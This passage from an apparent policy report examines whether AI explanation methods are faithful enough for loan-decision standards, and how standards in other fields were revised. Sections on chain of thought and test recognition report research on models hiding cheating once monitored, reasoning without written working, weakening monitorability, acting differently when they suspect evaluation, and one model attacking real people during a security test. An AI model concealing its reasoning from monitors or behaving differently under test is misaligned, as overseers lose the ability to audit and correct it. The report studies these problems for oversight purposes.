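DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, almost twice its score in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The higher score is therefore only weak evidence that the model became more faithful.

Young searched the reasoning texts and the final answers separately for words that suggest an acknowledgement. Such words appeared in about 88% of the reasoning texts but only 29% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Counting words is a crude measure, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A lender that sends the applicant only the model's final answer would leave out most of the acknowledgements.

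### Capability, training and the need to write

Young found almost no link between a model's size and its faithfulness. But size is a poor measure of capability, and Young's figures suggest a link between faithfulness and accuracy. The six most accurate models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning 78% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the other six. The newer models from DeepSeek and Qwen were also more faithful than the older ones. With only 12 models, these patterns could reflect differences in training, but they count against the idea that more capable models are always less faithful.

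Newer evidence from frontier models suggests the opposite. A chain of thought is most informative when the model cannot do the task without writing it, because the decisive steps then have to appear in the text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any working. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press article on the results, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested before it had reached about 6 minutes.

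The 40-minute figure comes from maths problems, so it cannot be applied directly to loan applications. But assessing an ordinary application probably takes less step-by-step reasoning than solving a hard competition problem. A model that can solve such problems without writing out its reasoning may well be able to decide to refuse a loan before it writes any of its reasons. Those reasons could still be accurate, but the model would no longer need to write out its actual reasoning to reach the decision.

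AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Because the models were instructed to omit the content, the results do not show how often models do so in normal use. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring reasoning useful, especially when a model needs long reasoning to do something wrong.

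*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., May 2026) warned that AI systems might become harder to audit and monitor. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Google DeepMind also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning.

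Training can also make a model's reasoning more or less faithful, depending on what developers reward. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, rewarding correct answers made the reasoning slightly more faithful before progress stalled. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned the hints in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. The same year, OpenAI researchers penalised a model during training when a monitor detected signs of cheating in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it.

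If a conformity test scored the reasoning text, developers would have a reason to train models to produce text that scores well. The OpenAI result shows that such training can destroy the information the test was meant to measure. Young cites work in which training for consistency between reasoning and answers narrowed the gap, so training on the text is not always harmful. But an outside assessor could not easily tell which kind of training had produced a good score.

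Even a faithful record of a model's reasoning may be a bad justification for its actions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a security test. In replications, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that the targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The bad reasoning may have caused the attacks, in which case the text was faithful, or the model may have been rationalising. Reading the text does not show which explanation is right, but comparing it with the model's answers to direct questions at least shows that something is wrong.

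### Looking inside the model

A language model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers, and most of these numbers help represent many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite such a list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, represents one idea that a person can understand, such as "short of money". Circuit tracing then maps how features affect one another as the model produces an output.

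Anthropic published the best-known demonstration in March 2025. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the researchers found internal features for Texas. Replacing these with features for California changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento. This experiment is better evidence than a convincing heatmap, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and got the predicted effect. But they reported that the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

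In the same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders. The team wanted to detect harmful intent in users' messages. Classifiers built on autoencoder features performed worse on unfamiliar kinds of messages than simple classifiers built directly on the model's internal activity. The team decided to make this research a lower priority.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with ones that researchers trained only in part, leaving the rest random. On a test of identifying concepts from five features at a time, the partly random autoencoders scored within 3 to 8% of the fully trained ones. A good score on that test is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts.

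In October, *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reported that an autoencoder's learned features did better than a random dictionary of the same size at matching terms that mean the same thing, for example across languages or biomedical vocabularies. The researchers had written down in advance what result would make them change their claim. On the biomedical tasks, the learned features scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random ones, on a scale from 0 to 1 that is higher when the right match ranks nearer the top. The random dictionary did worse than the model's plain internal activity on every task.

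These two findings are compatible. The October comparison used a completely random encoder, whereas the February one used partly trained autoencoders, in which the trained part could make up for the rest. Matching terms is also a different task from identifying concepts. Learned features evidently carry real information, but neither result shows that a feature labelled "short of money" caused a particular refusal.

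*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that an autoencoder can perform well without its features being reproducible. So two auditors could each train a good autoencoder on the lender's model and get different lists of features.

A firm might also try a familiar method inside the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used SHAP to score 116 autoencoder features, then strengthened each feature in the model and measured the effect. The scores were modestly related to the size of the effects, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28, but had no reliable relation to their direction. A loan applicant given such scores would learn roughly which factors mattered, but not whether they counted for or against her. The weights of a simple classifier did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

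Internal methods are nevertheless already in use on frontier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored whether the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. The judge found this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Such audits can pick up influences that a model never writes down. But nobody knows the true rate, so we cannot tell from this figure how accurate the tools are.

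### Models that recognise a test

Recent models often recognise when they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs of one pre-release test. A one-off conformity test may therefore show how a model explains itself to an examiner rather than to an applicant.

It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% when it did not. This is only a correlation, and the scenes that most resemble a test may also be the ones with the most obvious danger. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which changing a model's awareness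 of a test altered its behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. It also cites an experiment in which adding or deleting written suspicions of a test had little effect on open-weight models' answers.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that once developers have documented such an effect, they must narrow the safety claims they base on the test. The same reasoning should apply to claims about explanations, although none of these experiments compared the reasons a model gave in a test with those it gave to real users. The hint test is especially easy to spot because some of its hints mention an answer key or an automated grader. Assessors could instead plant influences in ordinary loan files, then check whether models recognise the test using Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues' *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how easily models recognise a given evaluation.

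### How quickly the evidence has changed

| Family | Best evidence for | Best evidence against | Models tested | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | TracLLM named the right passages 94–98% of the time in long documents (Wang and colleagues) | Rankings changed once a model had learned the content of the passages (Trinh and colleagues) | For: Llama 3.1 8B. Against: Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and 32B | For: June 2025. Against: July 2026 |
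| Stated reasons and chain of thought | The best model's reasoning acknowledged 90% of the hints that changed its answers (Young) | A model solved 40-minute maths problems without writing any working (凤凰网) | For: DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Against: GPT-6 Astra | For: March 2026. Against: December 2026 |
| Internal interpretability | Learned features clearly beat a random dictionary at matching terms (*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*) | Partly random autoencoders came within 3–8% of trained ones (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*) | Both: open-weight models | For: October 2026. Against: February 2026 |

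In each of the three families, the best evidence for the methods and the best evidence against them appeared 8 to 13 months apart. The later evidence was unfavourable for attribution and stated reasons, and favourable for internal interpretability. A committee judging the families in April 2026 would have had good reason to prefer chain of thought to sparse autoencoders, but by December it would have had to reconsider both.

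Some of the change came from the tests, as with DeepSeek-R1's two scores. But the jump from 6 to 40 minutes came from the models, and a committee could not have prevented it by choosing a better test. EN 18286 took almost three and a half years to gain legal effect. At the pace shown in the table, the evidence on an explanation method could change direction at least three times in that period, and several more times before the standard's five-year review.

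## Studies of how people judge explanations

When experiments on models keep changing what researchers conclude about a method, a standards committee may prefer to test explanations on people. A clause could require, for example, that 80% of readers find a lender's explanations clear and convincing. Such a test is fairly cheap, and a firm can repeat it whenever it changes its model.

Readers see only the text of an explanation. If one lender's model relied on an applicant's savings and another's on her postcode, both lenders could send her the same letter saying she was rejected because of her savings, and readers would have no reason to score the two letters differently. Readers' approval could still be indirect evidence of faithfulness if people generally preferred faithful explanations to other kinds. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving people explanations that are empty,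 meaningless or invented after the fact.

### Approval of empty and invented explanations

In 1978, Langer and colleagues found that people would accept an excuse with no real information in it if the inconvenience to them was small. A small 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues found that empty explanations raised trust in a nutrition app about as much as real ones.

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a larger experiment with 189 people in three equal groups. Participants practised choosing the age at which someone should claim a US state pension to receive the most money over their lifetime. After each choice, everyone saw the right answer. One group also got an informative explanation, for example that people with long lifespans should claim later to increase their monthly payments. Another group got an empty explanation, such as that claiming at 70 pays the most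 in the long run. Everyone then took a test without help.

In the test, people given informative explanations missed the best age by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 years for those given empty explanations and 2.9 for those given none. Yet the two groups that got explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. In a chess-puzzle experiment by the same team, *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), informative explanations also improved people's scores but made no significant difference to their satisfaction.

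People do not approve of every explanation, however. Shymanski and colleagues expected empty explanations to satisfy people more than no explanation, but found no significant difference. They also cite a 2019 experiment by Nourani and colleagues, in which people judged an image classifier to be less accurate when its heatmaps clashed with their expectations. People can evidently mark down explanations that look wrong, but these can include faithful explanations of a flawed model.

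An empty explanation also differs from an unfaithful one, since it may be true that claiming at 70 pays the most. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite more direct evidence from a 2024 study, in which people who saw a language model's responses in isolation trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones.

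Palod and colleagues gave each of 125 high-school graduates eight difficult exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was right. They were split into five groups of 25, and each group saw different material alongside the answers.

| Material shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Rated helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer |
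|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% | Not asked |
| R1's reasoning text | 75% | 54% | 57% |
| A summary of that text | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% | 72% |

A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered, and it had no information about how R1 had reached its answers. Participants still found V3's one-sided arguments more helpful than R1's own reasoning for understanding how R1 had reached them. R1's reasoning text may also be unfaithful, and people may have disliked it for being long or hard to follow, so the study did not cleanly compare a true account with a false one. Even so, a clause with a pass mark of 80% on this question would accept only V3's one-sided arguments.

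### Whether explanations help people catch errors

A better user study measures what people do with an explanation as well as whether they like it. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. The reasoning text raised acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, which would be a useful improvement if it held up. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points, while giving both sides lowered it by 7. The two-sided format is promising but needs a larger trial, because the groups were small and they report no significance tests with these figures.

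*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined studies of people making decisions with AI support. People did better with AI advice and explanations than with no support, but only slightly better than with the advice alone. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be smaller. The type of explanation made no significant difference. These results give a standards committee little support for requiring SHAP over other types of explanation as a way to improve users' decisions.

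The link between explainability and trust is similarly weak. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20, which would account for only about 4% of the variation in trust. Two-thirds of the studies measured trust by questionnaire, which can show that trust rose but not that the system deserved it.

Explanations may also affect reliance in opposing ways. In *Unveiling the Hidden Layer*, Matschak, Ilja and colleagues (2026) had 200 people classify prices with an AI's help, with or without an explanation of how each feature affected its advice. The explanations directly reduced harmful reliance on the AI, but they also made it seem more competent and led people to assign it more of the responsibility, which both increased over-reliance. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, so their estimates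 of how perceived competence and responsibility affected reliance depend on a statistical model. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) similarly reports that, with an assistant that answers questions about an AI's advice, people's greater trust and sense of understanding partly explained their over-reliance on the AI.

Expertise does not necessarily prevent this. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a clinical study of software that marks brief awakenings in sleep recordings. Participants' average trust in the software was 8.8 with explanations and 7.3 without, while their confidence in their own manual scoring was 8.4. The researchers concluded that one participant, who performed poorly, had misplaced trust in the AI. Doctors may respond differently to a heatmap on a scan, since sleep recordings are not pictures, but the result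 gives reason not to treat a clinician's confidence as proof that an explanation works.

People may judge a model's answers better when they can check something for themselves. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. A source helps a reader check an answer but does not show whether the model used that source to reach it.

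### Legal experts and automated judges

People who assess explanations professionally might be harder to satisfy. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts to assess explanations of refused loans under the GDPR. The researchers contacted about thirty experts and obtained nine usable questionnaires and six interviews of about half an hour each. The experts acted as internal legal consultants to an imaginary bank, but the researchers trained a real model for it on German credit records, with an accuracy of 81.5%.

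Each expert saw a chart of SHAP values for the whole model and two of three explanations of an individual refusal. The three explanations were a SHAP chart for the applicant, a table of counterfactuals from a method called DiCE, and a pair of if-then rules from a method called LORE. The experts assessed the explanations for two refusals, one correct and one in which the model had wrongly classed the applicant as high-risk.

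The experts generally found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. The overall SHAP chart contained nothing about the applicant's own case, and one expert suspected it could mislead her into thinking she could improve her chances by moving money from savings to a current account. The experts valued the concrete details in DiCE's counterfactuals, but one said these details did not help assess the risk of discrimination. They considered the individual SHAP charts clearly inadequate for checking whether a decision was lawful and fair. In the interviews, they tended to favour combining text and pictures, and two argued for adding a justification of the decision.

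State and colleagues told the lawyers in this study that the explanations were truthful to the model, so the study did not test whether lawyers can detect an unfaithful explanation. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. The lawyers gave nearly the same answers for the bank's correct refusal as for its mistaken one, but they were asked about the quality of the explanations, not whether the bank had made the right decision.

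The lawyers were the participants in these studies most like professional assessors, and they did notice confusing charts and missing information. But a clear, detailed letter could resolve many of their complaints without being any more faithful to the model than the charts were. An auditor who saw only the letter would be no better able than the applicant to tell whether it was faithful.

A certifier with thousands of explanations to check might use language models as judges. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 in this role. A small model forecast a household's weekly electricity use, and the two language models turned its SHAP values into prose. The same language models then did five judging tasks, including estimating the size of the forecast's error. When given the forecast, SHAP values and accuracy figures, they chose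 the right error range 42% of the time. When also given the prose explanation, they chose it 39% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

The prose explanations did not improve the judges' accuracy on any of the five tasks, but they made the judges more confident. Mismatched explanations raised confidence about as much as matching ones. When the inputs were unlike the forecasting model's training data, the explanations appeared to make the judges worse at flagging unreliable forecasts. Both judges are well behind current models, and their behaviour is not evidence about people. Still, a certifier should test any automated judge with mismatched explanations before relying on its approval.

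### The case for plausibility

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, argue that lay users often need something other than an account of the algorithm. If an AI recommends changing a patient's medication dose, a nurse may learn little from a list showing age at +0.12 and kidney function at +0.15. She needs to know why the change makes clinical sense. Meske and colleagues call systems built for this purpose "Explanatory AI" and intend them to complement technical explanation methods, not replace them.

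In a study of German home care, researchers interviewed and observed six nursing staff and interviewed six AI experts. The nursing staff wanted concrete examples, plain language and videos, and none said they wanted to understand how an algorithm worked. This is a good argument against giving everyone a SHAP chart. But much of what the staff asked for was help with care tasks and paperwork. They were not trying to overturn an automated decision about themselves, so their preferences do not show what a refused loan applicant needs.

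In the version of the paper accepted in September 2026, Meske and colleagues also say that plausibility does not replace fidelity, factual truth or agreement with professional knowledge. An explanation may leave out detail, but it must never give reasons that its basis does not support. A letter that gave savings as the reason for a decision based on postcode would break this rule, however short and clear.

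It is hard to decide what an explanation should leave out. Meske and colleagues accept omitting a secondary factor, and they let domain experts and the organisation using the system choose which factors must always appear. A lender may have an interest in treating postcode as secondary. When an explanation concerns a subject in general instead of a particular model's output, fidelity means agreement with the sources and professional knowledge behind the explanation. A text on why lenders care about savings could meet that standard without addressing why a particular applicant's loan was refused.

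Explanations that are easy to understand can also mislead people. Meske and colleagues cite 2025 work by Xuan and colleagues in which highly comprehensible explanations led people to infer things the explanations did not convey. They also cite a 2026 study by Papenkordt and colleagues in which verbal explanations led to more reliance than numerical ones, and combining the two increased blind trust. Adding an easy-to-read paragraph to a chart may therefore make readers more confident without making them better at finding mistakes.

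Whether plausibility is enough depends on what the reader intends to do with the explanation.

| Purpose | Is a plausible, factually correct account enough? | What a user study can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation or learning, such as a trainee asking why a dressing suits a wound | Often, if experts have checked the content | Whether people understand it and can apply it later |
| Deciding whether to follow advice | No, because the advice may be wrong in this case | Whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice |
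| Contesting a decision | No, the person needs the factors the model actually used | Whether people can turn those factors into an objection |
| Certifying a system | No, the certifier needs tests of the model itself | Whether the intended readers understand the explanations |

A reader test can therefore support a claim that people understand an explanation or rely on it sensibly, but not a claim that the explanation is true of the model. A control group makes the test more informative but does not remove this limit. The lender could give some readers a letter written for a different applicant. If they approved as often as readers of the correct letter, approval would be worthless as evidence. If they approved less often, they would have noticed only that the letter did not fit the file, and readers cannot tell from the file which parts the model used.

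## What happened to standards in other fields when the evidence changed

Standards for AI explanations are too new for us to know whether their owners would withdraw a method that failed. But economists have argued for forty years about how often inferior standards survive in other fields.

### Why an inferior standard might survive

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how the inventor of an early typewriter rearranged its keys by trial and error to stop the type bars jamming. By the 1890s, engineers had found other ways to prevent jams. Some rival machines had a more sensible keyboard, whose main row held ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of those machines began offering QWERTY as well.

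David attributed QWERTY's persistence to three conditions. A typewriter was of little use without a typist who knew its keyboard. Each new QWERTY typist or machine made QWERTY a better choice for the next buyer. Retraining typists was expensive, although manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply. Explanation methods meet these conditions only in part. A bank that has trained its staff to read SHAP charts will find it expensive to switch, but its charts work just as well if other banks use a different method.

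Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, put the idea into a model in which a technology improves as more people adopt it. These are some of the payoffs from one of his examples:

| Earlier adopters of the same technology | 0 | 30 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technology A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 |
| Payoff from technology B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 34 |

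The first adopter chooses A, because 10 is more than 4. This makes A slightly better for the next adopter, while B is still worth 4 because nobody has adopted it, so everyone after that chooses A too. After a hundred adopters, A is worth 20, although B would have been worth 34 if they had all chosen it instead.

In *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) object that real people are not this passive. The owner of technology B can pay early adopters to choose it and recover the money later. Adopters who expect a hundred others to follow will also choose B from the start. The keyboard story is also disputed. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on a rival keyboard paid for itself within ten days, but that keyboard's inventor, August Dvorak, had supervised the Navy's study. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that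 QWERTY is inferior. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) recounts a 2009 laboratory experiment by Hossain and Morgan in which no market stayed with an inferior product. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, argue that QWERTY was an efficient design and not an accident.

The critics have the stronger argument about keyboards, and David had said that one story could not establish how much of the world works this way. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) also sets a demanding test for lock-in, under which a choice that turns out badly is not a market failure if nobody could have known better at the time, or if changing course would cost more than it gained. By this test, a committee that required SHAP in good faith would have made no avoidable error at first, but it would make one if it kept the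 requirement after learning of a better method that was worth the cost of switching.

But the reassurance applies mainly to markets. Liebowitz and Margolis concede that less is known about choices made outside markets, and they are less confident that law escapes lock-in, because nobody can profit from replacing a bad rule the way a firm can from replacing a bad product. A company with a better explanation method cannot win customers from SHAP if a clause requires SHAP, so rules are a better comparison than keyboards for explanation standards.

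The three rules below all had problems, and the bodies responsible for them eventually acted. These cases illustrate what speeds up or delays a change, but three selected cases can't establish how often bad standards survive. That would also require counting the standards that held up, those that committees corrected without fuss, and those that are still wrong.

### Password rules

In 2004 NIST published a guideline on electronic authentication that advised people to use complex passwords and change them regularly. Federal agencies, companies and universities largely followed it, according to *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024).

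NIST's guideline scored password policies in bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability in which each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. The first character counted for 4 bits and each of the next seven for 2, so a policy requiring eight characters scored 18 bits. Requiring both capitals and non-alphabetic characters added 6 bits. The guideline's basic security level allowed an attacker at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so a site could permit 2^18/1,024 = 256 guesses under an 18-bit policy, or 16,384 with the 6-bit bonus. NIST admitted in the guideline that it did "not have much data on the passwords users choose under particular rules".

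Attackers later supplied the data by publishing stolen passwords. In October 2010, *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies*, by Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues, tested NIST's metric on a list of over 32 million passwords from the company RockYou. The permitted 256 guesses cracked 6% of passwords with at least eight characters, about 60 times the rate NIST considered acceptable. NIST had also recommended banning common passwords. With 50,000 of them banned, the permitted number of guesses still cracked almost nine times the acceptable share.

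People also used capitals in predictable ways. Among passwords that contained one, about 89% of the seven-letter strings were either all capitals or had a capital only at the start. The RockYou users had not been following a single password policy, so this was an indirect test of the rules. Passwords with a digit held out better at the start of a long attack, which gave the rules some support. However, the entropy score greatly overstated the security that policies provided. It rewarded passwords for looking strong to a person, much as an explanation metric can reward explanations for being plausible.

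NIST revised the guideline in 2011 and 2013, and recommended composition rules both times. In 2017, it reversed its position and said that sites "SHOULD NOT" impose them. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* explains that someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to respond to such rules with "Password1!". In July 2025, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) changed the wording to "SHALL NOT", which turned the advice into a ban. That revision took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 comments, according to NIST (2025).

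Practice changed more slowly than the standard's text. *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices* (Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan, 2022) found that 45% of 120 popular websites still required passwords to include particular types of character. Apthorpe and colleagues checked the published policies of 135 US and Canadian colleges up to May 2025, and 46% applied such composition rules to everyone. These colleges were among the most prestigious of their kind, so the share elsewhere may well be higher.

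Sahin, Al Roomi and colleagues interviewed 11 US website administrators in 2021 and 2022 about why they chose their password policies (*Investigating the Password Policy Practices of Website Administrators*). Three had kept the composition rules that came with their software. One made users change passwords regularly because his organisation had designed its system around an older edition of NIST's guideline. He required a mix of characters only for the most security-sensitive clients, to meet outside compliance requirements. The least sensitive clients had a simple length rule, which was closer to NIST's current advice. Eleven interviews cannot show how common each reason is, but a 2023 study of German companies, which Apthorpe and colleagues cite, similarly found that some firms still made staff change passwords regularly after the national cybersecurity agency had dropped that advice.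 In industries such as finance, other rules still required it.

David's conditions hardly apply to password rules. One website's rules do not have to match another's, and users need no retraining when a site drops them. The rules survived through software defaults, old documents and the demands of other organisations. An explanation method could survive in the same ways if it were the default in a popular software package, or if a bank's customers kept asking for it in a checklist based on a superseded standard.

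### Europe's fuel test

For decades, the European Union measured cars' fuel consumption and emissions with the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). A car on rollers followed a fixed 20-minute pattern of speeds, averaging about 34 km/h. The urban part dated from 1970, and regulators added a faster part in the early 1990s. The fixed pattern let buyers compare cars, but it also let manufacturers know the test in advance. In 1998 the Swedish researcher Per Kågeson warned that manufacturers could tune their cars to it.

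The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, later compared the official figures with fuel records from drivers, leasing companies and car magazines. Its reports give the following averages for how far carbon dioxide emissions on the road exceeded the official figure:

| Year of car | 2001 | 2011 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
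| Gap | 8% | 25% | 38% | 40% | 42% | 42% | 39% |

The figures come from successive reports with slightly different data, so the small changes after 2013 mean little. The large rise before then coincided with a change in how the test was used. In 2009 the EU set carbon dioxide limits for each manufacturer's new cars, with fines for exceeding them, and used the NEDC to check compliance. Many countries also based car taxes on the results. The ICCT attributed much of the growing gap to manufacturers making fuller use of the tolerances in the test procedure. The test became a worse guide to real driving as more money came to depend on it, another example of Goodhart's law.

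The EU could not drop the NEDC test immediately, because it had no replacement. A United Nations working group spent several years developing the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is longer and faster and leaves less room for interpretation. The UN body adopted it in March 2014. The EU applied it to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars a year later. Even then, officials had to convert WLTP results back into NEDC figures, because the limits up to 2020 were based on them.

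A scandal also damaged confidence in laboratory tests. In September 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers now worry that language models may similarly recognise an evaluation and behave differently during it. The scandal cannot explain why regulators began replacing the NEDC, because it concerned nitrogen oxides, not fuel consumption, and the UN had already adopted the WLTP.

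The new test, WLTP, is more accurate than the old one but still understates fuel use. In 2024 the European Commission reported data from fuel meters inside cars first registered in 2021. Petrol and diesel cars used about 20% more fuel than their WLTP figures, a gap roughly half as large as under the old test.

### SHA-1 and its retirement date

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. Digital signature software normally signs the hash instead of the whole file. If an attacker can make two files with the same hash (a collision), a signature on a harmless contract will also be valid for a fraudulent one. NIST published the hash function SHA-1 in 1995, and finding a collision was supposed to take about 2^80 attempts.

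In February 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method for finding two inputs with the same SHA-1 hash in about 2^69 operations, roughly 2,000 times fewer than brute force needs. That was still too many for anyone to carry out at the time, so nobody could yet show a forged document. NIST still told federal agencies in March 2006 to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical, and to switch to its successor, SHA-2, by the end of 2010. It later extended the deadline to the end of 2013.

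Websites took longer to stop using SHA-1. They use signed certificates to prove their identity, and a certificate works only if visitors' devices support its hash function. David described this kind of interdependence. In early 2016 the payment company Worldpay asked for an exemption from an industry ban on new SHA-1 certificates because some of its card terminals could not handle anything newer. Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting public SHA-1 certificates in January 2017. A month later, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash.

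The withdrawal was therefore well advanced before anyone produced a collision. NIST had also allowed SHA-1 to continue in uses where security did not depend on collision resistance. In December 2022 it announced that these remaining uses must end by 31 December 2030.

### What separated quick changes from slow ones

| | Password composition rules | NEDC | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2004 | 1970, extended in the early 1990s | 1995 |
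| Adverse evidence | 2010 | Warning in 1998, large gap measured by 2013 | 2005 |
| Change | Discouraged in 2017, forbidden in 2025 | New models in 2017, all new cars in 2018 | Federal signatures by the end of 2013, all uses by the end of 2030 |
| Delay to first change | 7 years | 19 years from the warning, 4 from the measured gap | 9 years |
| What kept the old rule alive | Software defaults, old guidance, other bodies' requirements | No ready replacement, limits and taxes based on the old test | Old devices and the need for compatibility |

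The length of each delay depends on which evidence and which change we count. If we count NIST's first instruction to agencies instead of its final deadline, the SHA-1 delay falls from nine years to 13 months. NIST was also responsible for the password guideline, and took seven years to change that advice. It had a replacement in both cases. For passwords, sites could require longer ones and ban common ones. A likely reason for the difference is that cryptographers could check the attack on SHA-1 mathematically, whereas the case against password rules depended on how people behave.

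Explanation methods are closer to passwords in this respect. Anyone can check a hash collision in seconds, and drivers can compare a fuel figure with their receipts, but an applicant has nothing to compare an explanation with. The nearest equivalent to a collision is a test where the real reason for a model's decision is planted in advance, such as the test using classifiers built to fool LIME and SHAP. But a firm can reply that its model is different, and only an examiner with access to that model could prove the firm wrong.

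A lender whose explanation method fails on a complex credit model can often switch to a scorecard. Capable models, such as current language models, have no comparable replacement. A failed standard for them would also be harder to replace than the NEDC was, because researchers do not yet agree on what a better test would measure. A committee that discovered a failure might keep the old clause to avoid having none.

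The owners of explanation standards can revise or withdraw them, but this helps only if it changes what the people following the standards do. NIST could change its password advice but not colleges' policies, while the EU could refuse to approve new cars tested the old way. A harmonised standard is more like the car test, because the European Commission can remove its legal effect. ISO/IEC TS 6254 is more like the password advice, and firms could keep citing an old edition for years.

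Switching explanation methods is harder than the changes in some of the other cases and easier than in others. Two lenders can use different methods without any of SHA-1's compatibility problems, and running a new method may take only a few lines of code. But a new method also requires new validation, training and paperwork, and the AI Act's exemption for older systems discourages changes. Even an easy change may still be slow. Dropping password composition rules takes very little effort, yet nearly half the colleges still had them eight years after NIST advised against them.

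## How an explanation standard can be kept open to revision

Standards bodies already have procedures for changing and withdrawing their standards, so a committee that learned that an explanation method fails on language models could act as quickly as NIST did on SHA-1. But few of these procedures require a committee to act.

### How ISO and IEC change a published text

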